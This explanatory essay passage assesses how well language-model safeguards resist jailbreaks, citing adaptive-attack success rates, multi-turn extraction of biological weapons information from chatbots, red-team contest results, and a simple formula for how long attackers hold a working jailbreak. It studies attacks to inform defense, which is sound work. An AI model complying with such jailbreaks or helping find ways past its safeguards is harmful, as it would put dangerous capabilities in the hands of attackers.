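The lag hypothesis has a discouraging precedent in image recognition. In 2013, researchers showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers proposed many defenses over the following decade, but attackers adapted and broke most of them, and there is still no general solution. Training on altered pictures helps, but it often reduces accuracy on normal ones and protects best against the kinds of change used in training.

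Jailbreaks look harder to prevent than attacks using altered pictures in one respect, because researchers can define exactly how much each pixel may change but can't list every way of phrasing a request. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers broke most of twelve published defenses for language models.

Adaptive attacks still work on some requests in 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models check each apparent success. The best adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5, usually within one or two revisions. The study's conclusion that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" goes too far, because an attacker who needed the answer to one particular question would still have failed about 94% of the time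 with that attack on Fable 5.

Biology safeguards also have gaps. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal biology jailbreak that same month, because Cisco's researchers used several turns and a model can fail on some requests without having a weakness that works on most of them.

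Gray Swan's public contests suggest that attackers have roughly kept pace with defenses overall. In the contest that ended on 27 November 2026, attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with about 3.4% in the spring of 2025. The tasks and models differed, so this does not show that defenses failed to improve. Success rates also varied widely by model, from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model.

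The lag hypothesis predicts that attackers will keep succeeding with little effort. This still holds for weakly defended models, but attacks on the best-defended systems now take more effort, though they still succeed. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in 2026, but they often needed hours even with inside access, whereas in 2023 anyone could copy a working prompt.

### Does a safeguard have to be perfect?

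Researchers who study images altered to fool models usually assume that the defender publishes a model and then does nothing more. A company that hosts its own model, however, can keep monitoring and patching it. Anthropic therefore aims only to make universal jailbreaks take so much time and effort to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose attackers take an average of *T* days to find a new universal jailbreak after the developer blocks the last one, and the developer takes an average of *D* days to notice and block it. The share of time during which attackers have a working jailbreak is then

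*exposure = D ÷ (T + D)*

| Time to find a jailbreak | Time to notice and block it | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 days | 88% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 30 days | 7 days | 19% |
| 30 days | 1 day | 3% |

Neither strong filters nor quick fixes are enough on their own. A developer that fixes jailbreaks within a day is still exposed half the time if attackers need a day to find another. The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak can therefore matter even if the expert always succeeds eventually.

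The formula is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that attackers must start again after each fix, but a fix may block one version of a jailbreak and leave similar versions working, as AISI expected for GPT-5.6. Attackers can also look for a second jailbreak while the first still works. *D* could be very long for someone who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost most of its own refusals on SecureBio's task, but OpenAI's production safeguards still stopped every request. However, strong safeguards can also hide a weak model until someone turns them off. If they had failed in this case, the model would have offered little further protection.

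Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a security company, told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the dangerous capability remains in the model. They may be enough to stop a novice who needs weeks of help with a biological weapon, since each further question gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse. They are much less useful against a skilled hacker who needs only one working exploit.
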